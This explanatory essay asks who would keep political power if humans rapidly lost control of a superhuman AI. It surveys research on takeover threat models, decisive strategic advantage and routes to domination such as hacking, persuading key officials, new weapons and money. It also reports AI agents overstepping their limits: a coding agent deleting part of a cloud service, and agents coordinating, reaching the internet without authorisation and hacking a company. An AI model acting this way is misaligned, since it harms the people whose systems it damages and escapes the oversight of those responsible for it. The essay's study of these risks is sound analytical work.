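# Who would hold political power after a rapid loss of human control over an AI system

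## What does it mean to lose control of an AI, and what counts as political power?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which an AI system acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend, and humans cannot direct or stop it. It may last minutes or be permanent, and it may affect one company's servers or the whole world. Most research on the subject concerns prevention. A smaller body of work deals with what would follow, including the political consequences. Suppose AI became vastly more capable than people within a short time, and humans then lost control of one such system or many copies of it. Which governments, companies or individuals would still have power?

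One answer is that no human institution would hold power, because every human hierarchy, including the company that built the system, would lose its significance at about the same time. The opposing answer is that states would keep their armies, their police and some control over the hardware the AI runs on, and that the AI might need human institutions for quite a while. Both answers can be right if they concern different events. Depending on the definition, "loss of control" can mean an AI running loose in a cloud provider's network for a weekend or one that nobody will ever switch off. "Power" is also ambiguous, since a president whose orders nobody carries out still has power in one sense of the word.

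### What counts as losing control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". An autonomous AI acts without a person approving each step, and a general-purpose AI can do many kinds of work.

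That wording doesn't specify how long the failure must last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, is stricter and reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that did not respond to its shutdown command for an afternoon would arguably meet the European definition but would clearly fall short of the stricter one. Somani and colleagues found that governments share no framework for analysing such events and have no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so two governments could disagree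 about whether the same event was an emergency.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control instead of setting a single threshold. It plots twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic impact as a rough proxy. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is possible but difficult and perhaps ruinously expensive. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, which in the paper means human extinction.

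The scale omits the outcome that raises the question of political power. In this outcome, which lies between an AI that people can still contain and one that has killed everyone, people are alive but have permanently lost control, and somebody or something decides how they live. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment from their study because they considered it too uncertain. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, draws the main line between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible, and notes that the impossible cases need not end in extinction. They range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

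The duration of a loss of control is a poor guide to its reach. According to Gruetzemacher, an AI would need data centres, networks, robots, factories and a power supply to operate across the whole world, but only some of these to survive in one region. A loss of control could therefore be lasting but local, as when a copy of the AI persists on machines that nobody can find but can do little from there. It could also be global but brief, as when a fault halts services on several continents until engineers repair it.

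### Whose control, and over what?

All these definitions concern control over the AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from the other end, with the things people want to get done. Their complaint is that writers on the subject rarely say what control is. On their definition, an actor is in control if it can set goals that it could plausibly attain and can then reliably attain them, provided the result was not coming anyway. (Nobody controls the sunrise.) This takes four things:

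- The actor must be able to set goals and change them.
- It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The people and machines under it must pursue goals that fit its own.

Any account of control therefore has to specify who is in control and at what level. If a delivery driver steals the truck, the company has lost control of its parcels, but the driver has not. A loss of control at a low level may also stay there or spread to higher levels. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the *Titanic*, which would have stayed afloat and probably reached New York if only four compartments had flooded. Five flooded, and the crew lost the ship. The losses also differed greatly between people. Passengers who got into lifeboats lost their luggage and their schedule but kept their lives.

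Several actors can lose control at once without anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues describe how, in December 2025, an AI coding agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours that also took down the services that relied on it. The agent gained no political power as a result. An AI fault in transport or communications could likewise prevent a cabinet or a company board from meeting and making decisions. Dependence on a few suppliers makes such joint failures more likely. The same paper cites a 2025 count in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language-model use that businesses buy through programming interfaces.

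This definition is so broad that a deadlocked parliament has lost control even without any AI involved, so "loss of control" here keeps its narrower meaning of losing control over the AI. But Chin and colleagues have noticed that writers often imply that whoever loses control of a powerful AI also loses the ability to shape the world, and that few explain how the first leads to the second. The two answers above disagree about whether it does, and for whom.

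### Fast takeoff

Much depends on how much time people would have. In a 2014 scheme that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs, or rises from human-level AI to superintelligence, by duration: slow ones take decades to centuries, moderate ones months to years, and fast ones minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Even that would be extraordinary by historical standards. Usage varies, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) counts a jump within months as fast. Here, "fast takeoff" means a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days to months, too quick for institutions to adapt.

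The usual reason for expecting a rapid loss of control is a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. AI that can do AI research produces better AI, which does the research faster, and so on. This could happen inside a laboratory, on systems the company has not released, so outsiders would learn of it late.

There are reasons to doubt that humans would lose control quickly. Self-improvement may hit diminishing returns and stop. A stronger objection comes from *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), which compares intelligent agents with one that acts at random. When the remaining tasks are easy, the random agent also finds productive actions quickly, and superintelligence speeds up the work only 1.8 times. Intelligence makes a large difference only when there are many uncertain hypotheses to test, and testing them in the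 physical world takes time, which would slow a superintelligence down.

This objection is strong for weapons, factories and medicine. It seems weaker to me for software, where an AI can run many of its tests on a computer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar distinction, with mathematics and computer science speeding up far more than particle physics or drug development. A takeoff could therefore be fast in some fields and slow in others, so an AI might outpace every ministry online while still having to wait for people to build it a power station.

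Human decision-making would not speed up to match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19. The US regulator held a key meeting on the vaccine's emergency authorisation almost a month after the trial results were announced. The delay was possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, which is longer than a one-week takeoff would last.

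A fast takeoff does not have to involve loss of control. A developer might keep control of a system that became superhuman in a month, and might then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. People might also lose control without a fast takeoff, through the drift and growing dependency that *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts with a single threshold event.

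### What political power consists of

The best-known definition of the state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he defined the state by the means it uses, as a group of people that successfully claims that it alone may rightfully use violence in its territory. This claim is usually called the monopoly on legitimate force. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. Law and doctrine establish the claim, but whether it succeeds is a matter of fact, so an event can end a state's monopoly without changing any of its laws.

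Weber gave three grounds on which people accept a ruler as legitimate: tradition, personal charisma and legality. To run a country, a ruler also needs a staff who carry out orders, and pay and honour keep them loyal. The ruler also needs the material means of administration, such as granaries and armouries for a medieval lord, or telephone networks, databases and the payroll system for a modern government. Weber stressed the discipline of officials who carry out orders they think mistaken; without it, he thought, the whole apparatus would collapse. A ruler's power therefore consists largely of what other people do, and a ruler who is physically unharmed can still lose it if those people stop obeying.

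Suppose an uncontrolled AI is running in a data centre, and a minister signs an order for network operators to disconnect the data centre, as the law allows in an emergency. The telephone system is down, so the operators never receive the order and do nothing. The minister still holds office, and a court would still uphold the order. In Chin and colleagues' terms, sensing and deciding worked, but intervention failed.

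The chain could break in other places too. Forged reports could convince the minister that nothing was wrong, so the minister would never give the order. The operators might receive a genuine order along with three fake ones and not know which to follow. Or they might obey at once and find that the switch no longer works.

The minister has formal authority, the legal right to command, but at that moment lacks meaningful power. An actor has meaningful power, whatever its title, if it can change what happens and can refuse or reverse what others want. A night-shift engineer who can pull out the cable has some, even without formal authority. Formal authority is a source of meaningful power as long as orders arrive and people believe them, since many people will carry out a lawful order simply because it is lawful.

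States, companies and AI developers hold power by different means, so they could lose it in different ways and at different times. States have law and force, and the officials, soldiers and police who apply them. Companies have property and infrastructure. The owner of a data centre can cut off a customer without military approval, as can the operator of the cables or the power plant. But companies still depend on the state, because without courts and police, control of property depends on who has physical access to it.

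AI developers have two assets that most other companies lack. The first is model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with this file and enough computers can run the model. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which keeps most others out. The second asset is expertise. Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems arose and how it did in internal tests, and they have in-house systems more capable than anything the public can use. Governments lack much of this knowledge. But anyone with access to the weights can copy them, which isn't true of a tank or a power station. If an AI has copied its own weights to machines elsewhere, the developer still owns the file but no longer decides where it runs.

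### Four outcomes

Claims about who would keep power usually depend on an often unstated assumption about how the loss of control ends. Most of these claims fit one of four endings, and the later sections group them by ending.

In the first, humans stop the AI, and it is *contained*. Gruetzemacher counts an AI as contained even if it survives, as long as it can no longer operate freely, but warns that people must remove the threat before they relax the measures, because dormant copies could start up again. Containment may also be disruptive, since the harshest measures on Gruetzemacher's scale include shutting down the power supply. In the second, the situation is *contested*, and neither side prevails. The AI holds some machines and perhaps some territory, people hold others, and each side can hurt the other.

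The third outcome is that the AI *rules through* human institutions. Ministries, courts and companies keep operating, but their decisions serve the AI. They retain formal authority without meaningful power, and lower-ranking officials might not notice for a long time. The fourth outcome, of which human extinction is the extreme case, is that human institutions are *displaced*. They no longer matter because the AI has no use for them and they cannot obstruct it.

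One outcome can turn into another, so a government that is winning in the first week may not be winning in the tenth. The two opening answers also concern different outcomes. People who expect every hierarchy to fall together are thinking of displacement, or of rule through offices that no longer hold real power. People who expect states to keep their levers, meaning ways to stop, hurt or bargain with an uncontrolled AI, are thinking of containment or a contest. The claim that generals would still matter is nearly true by definition if the AI is contained, but false if human institutions are displaced.

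## Why might governments, companies and AI developers all lose power together?

Governments, companies and AI developers might all lose power together because, as Weber pointed out, rulers depend on the obedience of others. An AI that had escaped control and become far more capable than people might not respond to law, pay or threats. In that case, a head of state, a majority shareholder and the engineer who trained the system would all be equally unable to command it.

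Writers on the subject seldom set the argument out step by step, but their versions have roughly this structure:

1. The AI's aims differ from those of its makers, so it does not follow their orders.
2. Its lead over humans, and over any other AI that humans could use against it, becomes overwhelming.
3. Humans cannot shut it down.
4. It does not need human institutions for long.
5. Therefore no office, fortune or legal ownership of the system gives anyone power over it.

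### If one premise fails

If the AI shares its makers' aims and follows their instructions, nobody has lost control of it. Governments, companies and AI developers then do not all lose power together, because whichever of them commands the AI becomes more powerful than the others.

An AI wouldn't have to be hostile for governments, companies and developers to all lose power, as long as it refused to take their orders. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, grants that a world full of powerful AIs outside human control might be good to live in, but says it would not be our world. He makes this point in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). If such an AI ran the hospitals superbly and ignored the health minister, patients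 would be better off, but the minister would still have no power.

If the AI disobeys but has only a modest lead, an army or a rival company's AI could beat it, or at least hold it off. The institutions that command these defences would then matter more than before. How large a lead would rule this out is an empirical question.

If somebody can still shut the AI down, the outcome depends on who that is. Suppose the AI runs only in American data centres and the owners can cut off the electricity. The owners, and a US government able to give them orders, would then keep some power over the AI that the government of Brazil lacks, so governments and companies would not all lose power together.

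Alternatively, the AI might need people, for instance to repair turbines or staff chip factories. It would have to keep them working, and could do so through existing ministries and companies, whose officials might even be able to bargain. This arrangement would last only as long as the AI needed people, which is why the premise includes the words "for long".

These premises are correlated. A larger lead makes shutdown harder and probably shortens the period in which the AI needs human help, so multiplying four separately estimated probabilities would underestimate the chance that all four hold. The speed of the takeoff also matters, because in a slow one governments might lose the ability to shut the AI down years before it could run without their power stations.

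### From losing the AI to losing the country

Aguirre writes that if humanity loses control to AI, the US government, the Chinese Communist Party and every other government lose control of their countries. He concludes that AI companies are taking part, whether they mean to or not, in "the potential overthrow of world governments, including their own".

If humanity's loss of control means that no person or group can decide anything important, then governments have lost power too. But people could lose control of an AI without governments losing control of their countries. For example, if nobody could switch off an AI, but it only worked on mathematics in a rented server hall, every government would still be in charge of its territory.

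Aguirre gives two reasons why governments, companies and AI developers might lose power together. The first is competition. Companies and armies that let AI make decisions will outperform those that wait for people, so the others will have to follow, until humans merely approve what the AI proposes. The second is that a superintelligence would be too fast and complex for people to direct. Aguirre compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not direct it in any useful sense.

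Aguirre supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics. Roughly, a controller needs at least as many possible responses as the system it controls has ways of varying. How much variety a controller needs depends on its goal, so the law is a weaker objection to control than it first appears. A government that only wanted to switch a system off would need a response to each way the system could keep running, and could ignore everything else about it, though even that might be more than the government could manage. Aguirre says only that the impossibility of control "approaches" a mathematical fact, and he hopes that some carefully constructed general intelligence could have provable safety properties.

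He also uses the fern to answer a plan he attributes to AI companies, in which each generation of AI helps align the next, meaning give it the aims its makers intend. In his story, the fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive. Whether General Motors then looks after the fern depends almost entirely on whether its leaders care about ferns. The story assumes that the instructions lose their force on the way up, which is what the companies' research would have to prevent.

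In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre writes that to control an AI system, people would have to be able to understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they could do none of this reliably with a superintelligence. In his view, such a system would absorb power instead of giving it to its users as a tool does, and its first developer "would not control or possess it for long if at all".

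The same paper offers an analogy of a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, almost 17 days pass for everyone else. In *Import AI 435* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, describes how the well-meaning staff start to work around someone who is hardly ever available and try to move as many decisions as possible to themselves. Clark found the analogy "quite persuasive".

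Since the staff in this story are well-meaning, Aguirre's conclusion might hold even for an AI that broadly shared its makers' aims. But the executive keeps the title and the authority to sign documents, so the result is closer to rule through human institutions than to their displacement. The executive could also tell everyone to wait. That would be ruinous if competitors kept going, but a company without serious rivals could withstand the delay. The speed argument is therefore most convincing in a close race and less convincing for a developer far ahead of its rivals.

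### A race without a winner

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Max Tegmark, in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), called this a "suicide race", driven by the false hope that AGI would give its creator power. He argued that AGI would set off an intelligence explosion, that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that it might end up in charge of the infrastructure on which American security depends. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre directs, so their agreement carries less weight than two independent judgements would.

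Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' summary of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In an endorsement on the book's website, Fiona Hill, a former official of the US National Security Council, describes the AI they envisage as having no need for humanity and ample capacity to eliminate it. If it did so, governments, companies and AI developers would all lose power because nobody would be left to hold it. MIRI has said that its research leaders put the probability of extinction at more than 90% if governments do not act aggressively and soon.

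A review in Lawfare found their central thesis unproven. It lists three questions they leave open: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what would happen before the first superhuman system arrives. The political argument could hold despite some of these doubts, because it doesn't depend on extinction. Someone who thinks nearly everybody would survive could still believe that governments would end up powerless.

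Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), start from the other side's assumptions. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals, and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and then describe three barriers between a state and victory:

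- **War.** Rivals who expect to end up at the winner's mercy have reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds.
- **Loss of control.** Only a very rapid leap gives a decisive advantage, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one. A rapid leap also leaves the least time for developing methods of control.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people who command a controlled superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a successful coup far more likely.

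Tegmark claims that the world's leading experts agree that nobody can control such a system. Katzke and Futerman describe experts as divided on how hard control would be, and take no position on how likely people are to lose it. They argue that a system able to overwhelm the great powers' militaries would, by definition, threaten the survival of the state that built it if people lost control of it.

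An AI system that could help a state defeat its enemies could not necessarily defeat the state itself. The state might win a war with weapons that the AI designed but that the state's own factories built and its own soldiers operated. Together, the state and the AI would dominate the world, but the AI alone might not control any missiles. Katzke and Futerman partly answer this objection by pointing out that the ability to act autonomously is a key part of superintelligence's military value. The more weapons the AI operates without people, the more likely it is that a system able to defeat the enemy could also defeat its owner.

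Of the three barriers, only loss of control would take power from every hierarchy. A war might spare countries that stayed out of it, and a small group controlling a superintelligence would have more power than any government today. Katzke and Futerman therefore support a narrower claim than Tegmark's: a state that wants to survive should not race.

### Does an AI's gain have to be a human loss?

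All these authors expect an uncontrolled superintelligence to become powerful. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), points out that this doesn't by itself show that humans would lose power. He distinguishes "power over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, from "power to", the ability to achieve things. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other has lost something. But a party can gain "power to" without others losing out. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and influential, and the patients gain as well.

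The standard reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money, energy and computers help with almost any goal. Bales's working definition of power, taken from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), is the type of thing that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Anyone who argues that AI will gain power, that one side's gain is another's loss, and that humans must therefore lose has switched from this meaning, power to achieve things, to power over others.

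*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that there will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, that perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, and that some imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans. However, the last premise assumes that the power these agents seek will be over humans, which needs a separate argument.

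The five-step argument above has a similar gap at the end. Its conclusion is that nobody has power over the AI, but some people could still govern others without that power, just as mayors run cities without controlling the weather. Human hierarchies would lose their significance only if the AI also took away, deliberately or as a side effect, something they need to govern people.

Bales describes three forms this could take. The AI could dominate people by making them do things. It could incapacitate them by depriving them of the means to build good lives. Or it could disenfranchise them, so that humans no longer influence the direction of civilisation. One of these can happen without the others. In one of his examples, AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way and leave humanity most of the Earth's resources. Humans then have no say in almost everything that happens, yet every government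 on Earth could carry on. A prime minister would still have meaningful power, but only within a small part of the galaxy.

An AI might seek power over people because it wants their labour or because it fears them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that humans would probably use whatever power they had to disable or correct a misaligned AI, which gives it a reason to disempower them. The paper adds that military power is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

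This is plausible for an AI that people can still hurt, but it becomes less plausible as the premises of the five-step argument come true. An AI that humans cannot shut down, and that can do its work without them, has little to fear or gain from them. Bales uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for the range in which an AI is strong enough to rule people but still fears or needs them. He leaves open whether this zone exists. An AI might also pass through it, disempowering people for a while and then leaving them alone.

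Force might not be the AI's best option even inside the zone. Wars harm the winners too, and humans could retaliate using whatever AI they still controlled. An AI that wanted labour could hire people, and trading with them might also make them less inclined to attack it. Trade can create dependence, as Bales notes critics say of China's Belt and Road Initiative, but an argument for human disempowerment that relies on dependence is more complicated.

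Even a very strong AI would have one continuing reason to interfere in human affairs, because people might build a competing system. To prevent that, it would have to control chip factories, data centres and AI laboratories. Bales observes that removing a human threat might require only restricting access to a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. The AI would not have to run schools or courts. AI developers would then lose nearly all their power, as would armed forces that could bomb a data centre, while a town council might be barely affected.

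Everyone would lose power together if the AI's goals led it to take most of the world's resources, which would depend on how broad those goals were. Bales gives the example of a stock-trading system. A system meant only to advise on one trade within the next minute would then be finished, but one meant to make as much money as possible, without limits on time or method, would always have a use for more land, energy and computers. It could take these even from people who posed no threat and had nothing to offer. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 when he remarked that humans are made of atoms that an AI could use for something else.

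The argument that everyone loses power once the AI is free must therefore also assume either that the AI's goals are broad enough to require most of the resources human institutions depend on, or that it treats people as a serious enough threat to suppress those institutions everywhere. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such broad goals, though he guesses that they won't seek power insatiably. He accepts that the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's assumptions hold, but he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled.

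### If leaders believed the argument

Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* reports a prediction Tegmark made in the same month as his statement on the Manhattan Project proposal. He expected Washington and Beijing each to impose safety standards on AGI, as they do for medicines and aircraft, because neither would want one of its own companies to lose control of such a system. "They like their power," he said of the Chinese government. He thought the two governments would then press other countries to sign a treaty against building AGI until somebody had solved the control problem.

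The claim that the AI race will end in everyone's defeat is conditional. It describes what would follow if an AI system escaped human control. If governments believe the claim and stop racing, the defeat never comes, but the claim can still be true. As more leaders accept it, it becomes less likely that anyone will find out whether it was right.

A government with moderate doubts that it would lose control of superintelligence could accept that the danger is real and still race to build it. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that considers these two outcomes equally bad will race, because 10% is less than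 20%. If losing control is almost inevitable, as Tegmark believes, the same comparison favors stopping.

A state's choice also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their illustrative figures, read in the way that fits this description, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, so even a fairly distrustful state should hold back.

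That result depends on racing alone being worth little. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to think its rival was probably holding back before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did. According to *A Race to Extinction*, in Harvard International Review, many politicians and defence planners in both countries believe that the winner will secure global dominance, so they would presumably choose a high figure. Aguirre adds that each participant believes it would be the best steward of the power it hopes to win.

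It could be dangerous if only one government accepted that nobody can control superintelligence. That government would have a strong motive to sabotage its rival. To keep its authority, it might bomb data centres instead of signing a treaty. Aguirre's more hopeful precedent is the late Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders agreed to substantial arms reductions once they understood that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered attack disastrous for the attacker.

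The same reasoning might keep an uncontrolled AI from gaining an overwhelming lead. In the model of *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an AI that considers switching on a more powerful successor has the same problem as its human makers, because the successor would take all the resources for itself. A rational AI therefore leaves it switched off. The AI would not have this reason to hold back if it knew how to make the successor share its aims.

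In September 2026, nearly two years after Tegmark's prediction, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Tegmark's institute welcomed the calls but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

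## How large would the AI's lead have to be?

Governments, companies and AI developers would all lose power together only if an uncontrolled AI had an overwhelming lead over people. There is no agreed figure for how large that lead would have to be. It would depend on the ability and the task, since a modest lead in hacking might be enough to take over a badly defended network, but an enormous lead in mathematics would not stop a missile. The lead should be measured against people using the best AI systems that still obey them, which might include last month's version of the same model.

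### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls an overwhelming lead a decisive strategic advantage. Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the term to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means the ability to create a singleton and use it to "dictate the future". A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which can permanently prevent any threat to its position. The decision-maker can be of any kind, such as a democratic world government or an AI that runs the planet.

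Pimpale considers this too vague for judging particular cases and suggests a more practical definition. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, on its own, stop all others from developing stronger technology than it has while it continues to develop its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. At first, the holder would only have to keep the others from catching up, not govern them.

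The early Cold War shows why the definition should include willingness to use a lead. From the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers wanted to attack before the Soviet Union caught up. The idea went no further than a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower balked at the likely number of deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." An uncontrolled AI might have no such scruples, and no voters or allies to offend. It could then dominate with a smaller lead than a democratic government would need.

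Even a ruthless attacker must consider retaliation. Nuclear deterrence works if the victim of a first strike can still strike back, has leaders who would give the order, and can hurt the attacker in a way it cares about. Pimpale argues that an advantage is decisive only if it removes at least one of these conditions. A state would probably have to disable its enemy's missiles and submarines, or kill the leaders who could order their use. An AI has no cities or population to lose, so the last condition may already be missing. It does have hardware, though, and an AI that ran in a few known buildings would be easier to deter than one that had spread.

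### Four ways to turn thinking into power

Pimpale proposes asking the same questions about every possible route to domination: who could take it, what materials they would need, and what the breakout time is. Breakout time is how long they would have to control the AI before they had won or, for an AI acting by itself, how long it would have to go unstopped. Pimpale's routes range from drone swarms to nanotechnology, but for an uncontrolled AI most of them come down to hacking, persuasion, new weapons or money.

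Hacking does best on these tests. Cyberweapons need only a computer, so an AI could start from the machines it already runs on, perhaps within hours. Some present-day systems have already broken into a company's servers without being told to. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks to complete separately. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

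That is still far less than ruling a country. Defenders can use AI too, and Chan and colleagues think that defences against hacking could keep pace with attacks, although slow procedures in human organisations might hold defenders back. Hacking is also often what Pimpale calls a covert capability, which works only as long as the other side doesn't know about it, so an AI would have to use it before someone found and fixed the vulnerability.

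Persuasion doesn't need special materials either. Chan and colleagues mention targeted persuasion of key decision-makers as a threat to existing institutions. It could give an AI the armed force it most obviously lacks, since a persuaded general may bring an army. But people need time to read, consult colleagues and decide, and even an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than they do can't speed this up much.

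New weapons require the most materials. Pimpale points out that a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and a biological one requires a laboratory. An AI without robots would need people to do the work, whether or not they knew what it was for. Pimpale expects an early superintelligence to begin with technologies that people would otherwise have developed in the next 20 to 50 years, because these are the easiest to develop. Governments can therefore list many of the dangers in advance. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, though he got the mechanism wrong.

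An AI with money could hire workers, rent servers and eventually buy factories. It would need only a bank account to start, but the breakout time is probably years, and throughout that time the AI would depend on banks to honour its payments and courts to enforce its contracts. A government that learned an AI controlled the account could freeze it.

An AI could combine these routes, for instance by using stolen money to pay a laboratory. Pimpale argues that an actor with serious competitors would take the first route that looked good enough rather than wait for the best one, because waiting would give the others time to catch up. If so, an AI's lead would only have to be large enough for it to expect to win, and it might attack long before it was as strong as it could become.

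### An illustration: what three months are worth

Companies and governments usually describe a lead in months. To turn months into a ratio of capability, suppose that some measure of capability doubles every *d* months and that the leader is *L* months ahead. The leader's capability is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times its rival's. With a lead of three months, this gives:

| Doubling time (*d*) | Ratio for a three-month lead |
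|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 1.7 |
| 1 month | 8 |

The same three-month lead therefore gives a much larger advantage in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. Pimpale considers a decisive advantage less likely if takeoff is slow, because several projects would be improving quickly at the same time, with none far ahead.

The size of an AI's lead depends on how capability is measured. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of AI training about every four and a half months, which would make a three-month lead equal to a factor of 1.6. They also note that the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, which would make the factor 2. Some economists treat each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, as multiplying capability by about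 2.7. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so this method would implausibly make it about 2.7 times as powerful.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, but point out that neither quantity has an agreed measure. A growing gap doesn't show that control has become inadequate, and a gap that stays constant may already be unsafe.

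Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't measure power, because many contests have a threshold. If a lock takes a skill of 10 to open, a burglar with a skill of 11 can open it and one with a skill of 9 can't, although the first is only about 1.2 times as good. If the lock takes a skill of 100, a burglar with a skill of 80 fails, just as a beginner with a skill of 10 does. So an AI with a 1.2-fold lead could succeed where one with an eightfold lead would fail, depending on what each is trying to break.

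### Will, resources and access

Power also depends on things other than skill. The American economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's. The United States spent about $2.3 trillion on the war there, but the Taliban returned to power as it withdrew in 2021. In most wars, each side commits only part of what it has, so the outcome depends on will and resources as much as on technology.

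The comparison with the Taliban only half applies to an uncontrolled AI. Casualties or an approaching election would not make an AI give up a war, and if it believed that people were about to shut it down, it would have no reason to hold anything back. But it would start with far fewer resources than the Taliban had. It would have no territory or troops, and all its hardware would belong to someone else. Its intelligence would not be enough to free it from human control until it gained access to something it could use.

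The distinction between capability and power is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that knowledge and technology have given people today far more power than their distant ancestors, who had much the same brains. People could keep gaining power this way by using AI, so a machine that outperforms an unaided person does not necessarily outperform humanity. They also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations change slowly and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous.

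Slow adoption of AI would limit what an escaped AI could do, even though it wouldn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. If few power stations, weapons and factories can run without people, an AI could seize and operate few of them. This argument is weakest inside AI companies, which have adopted the technology very quickly. It also assumes that the AI available to people is good enough to offset the uncontrolled system's advantage, which depends on how far ahead that system is.

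### A second illustration: work that nobody can hurry

Suppose a project takes 100 days. People spend 80 of those days thinking, writing code and analysing results, and the other 20 waiting for physical processes, such as cells growing or concrete setting. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut the 80 days to 0.8 but would still have to wait the other 20, so it would finish the project in 20.8 days, about 4.8 times faster. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would go only 5 times faster.

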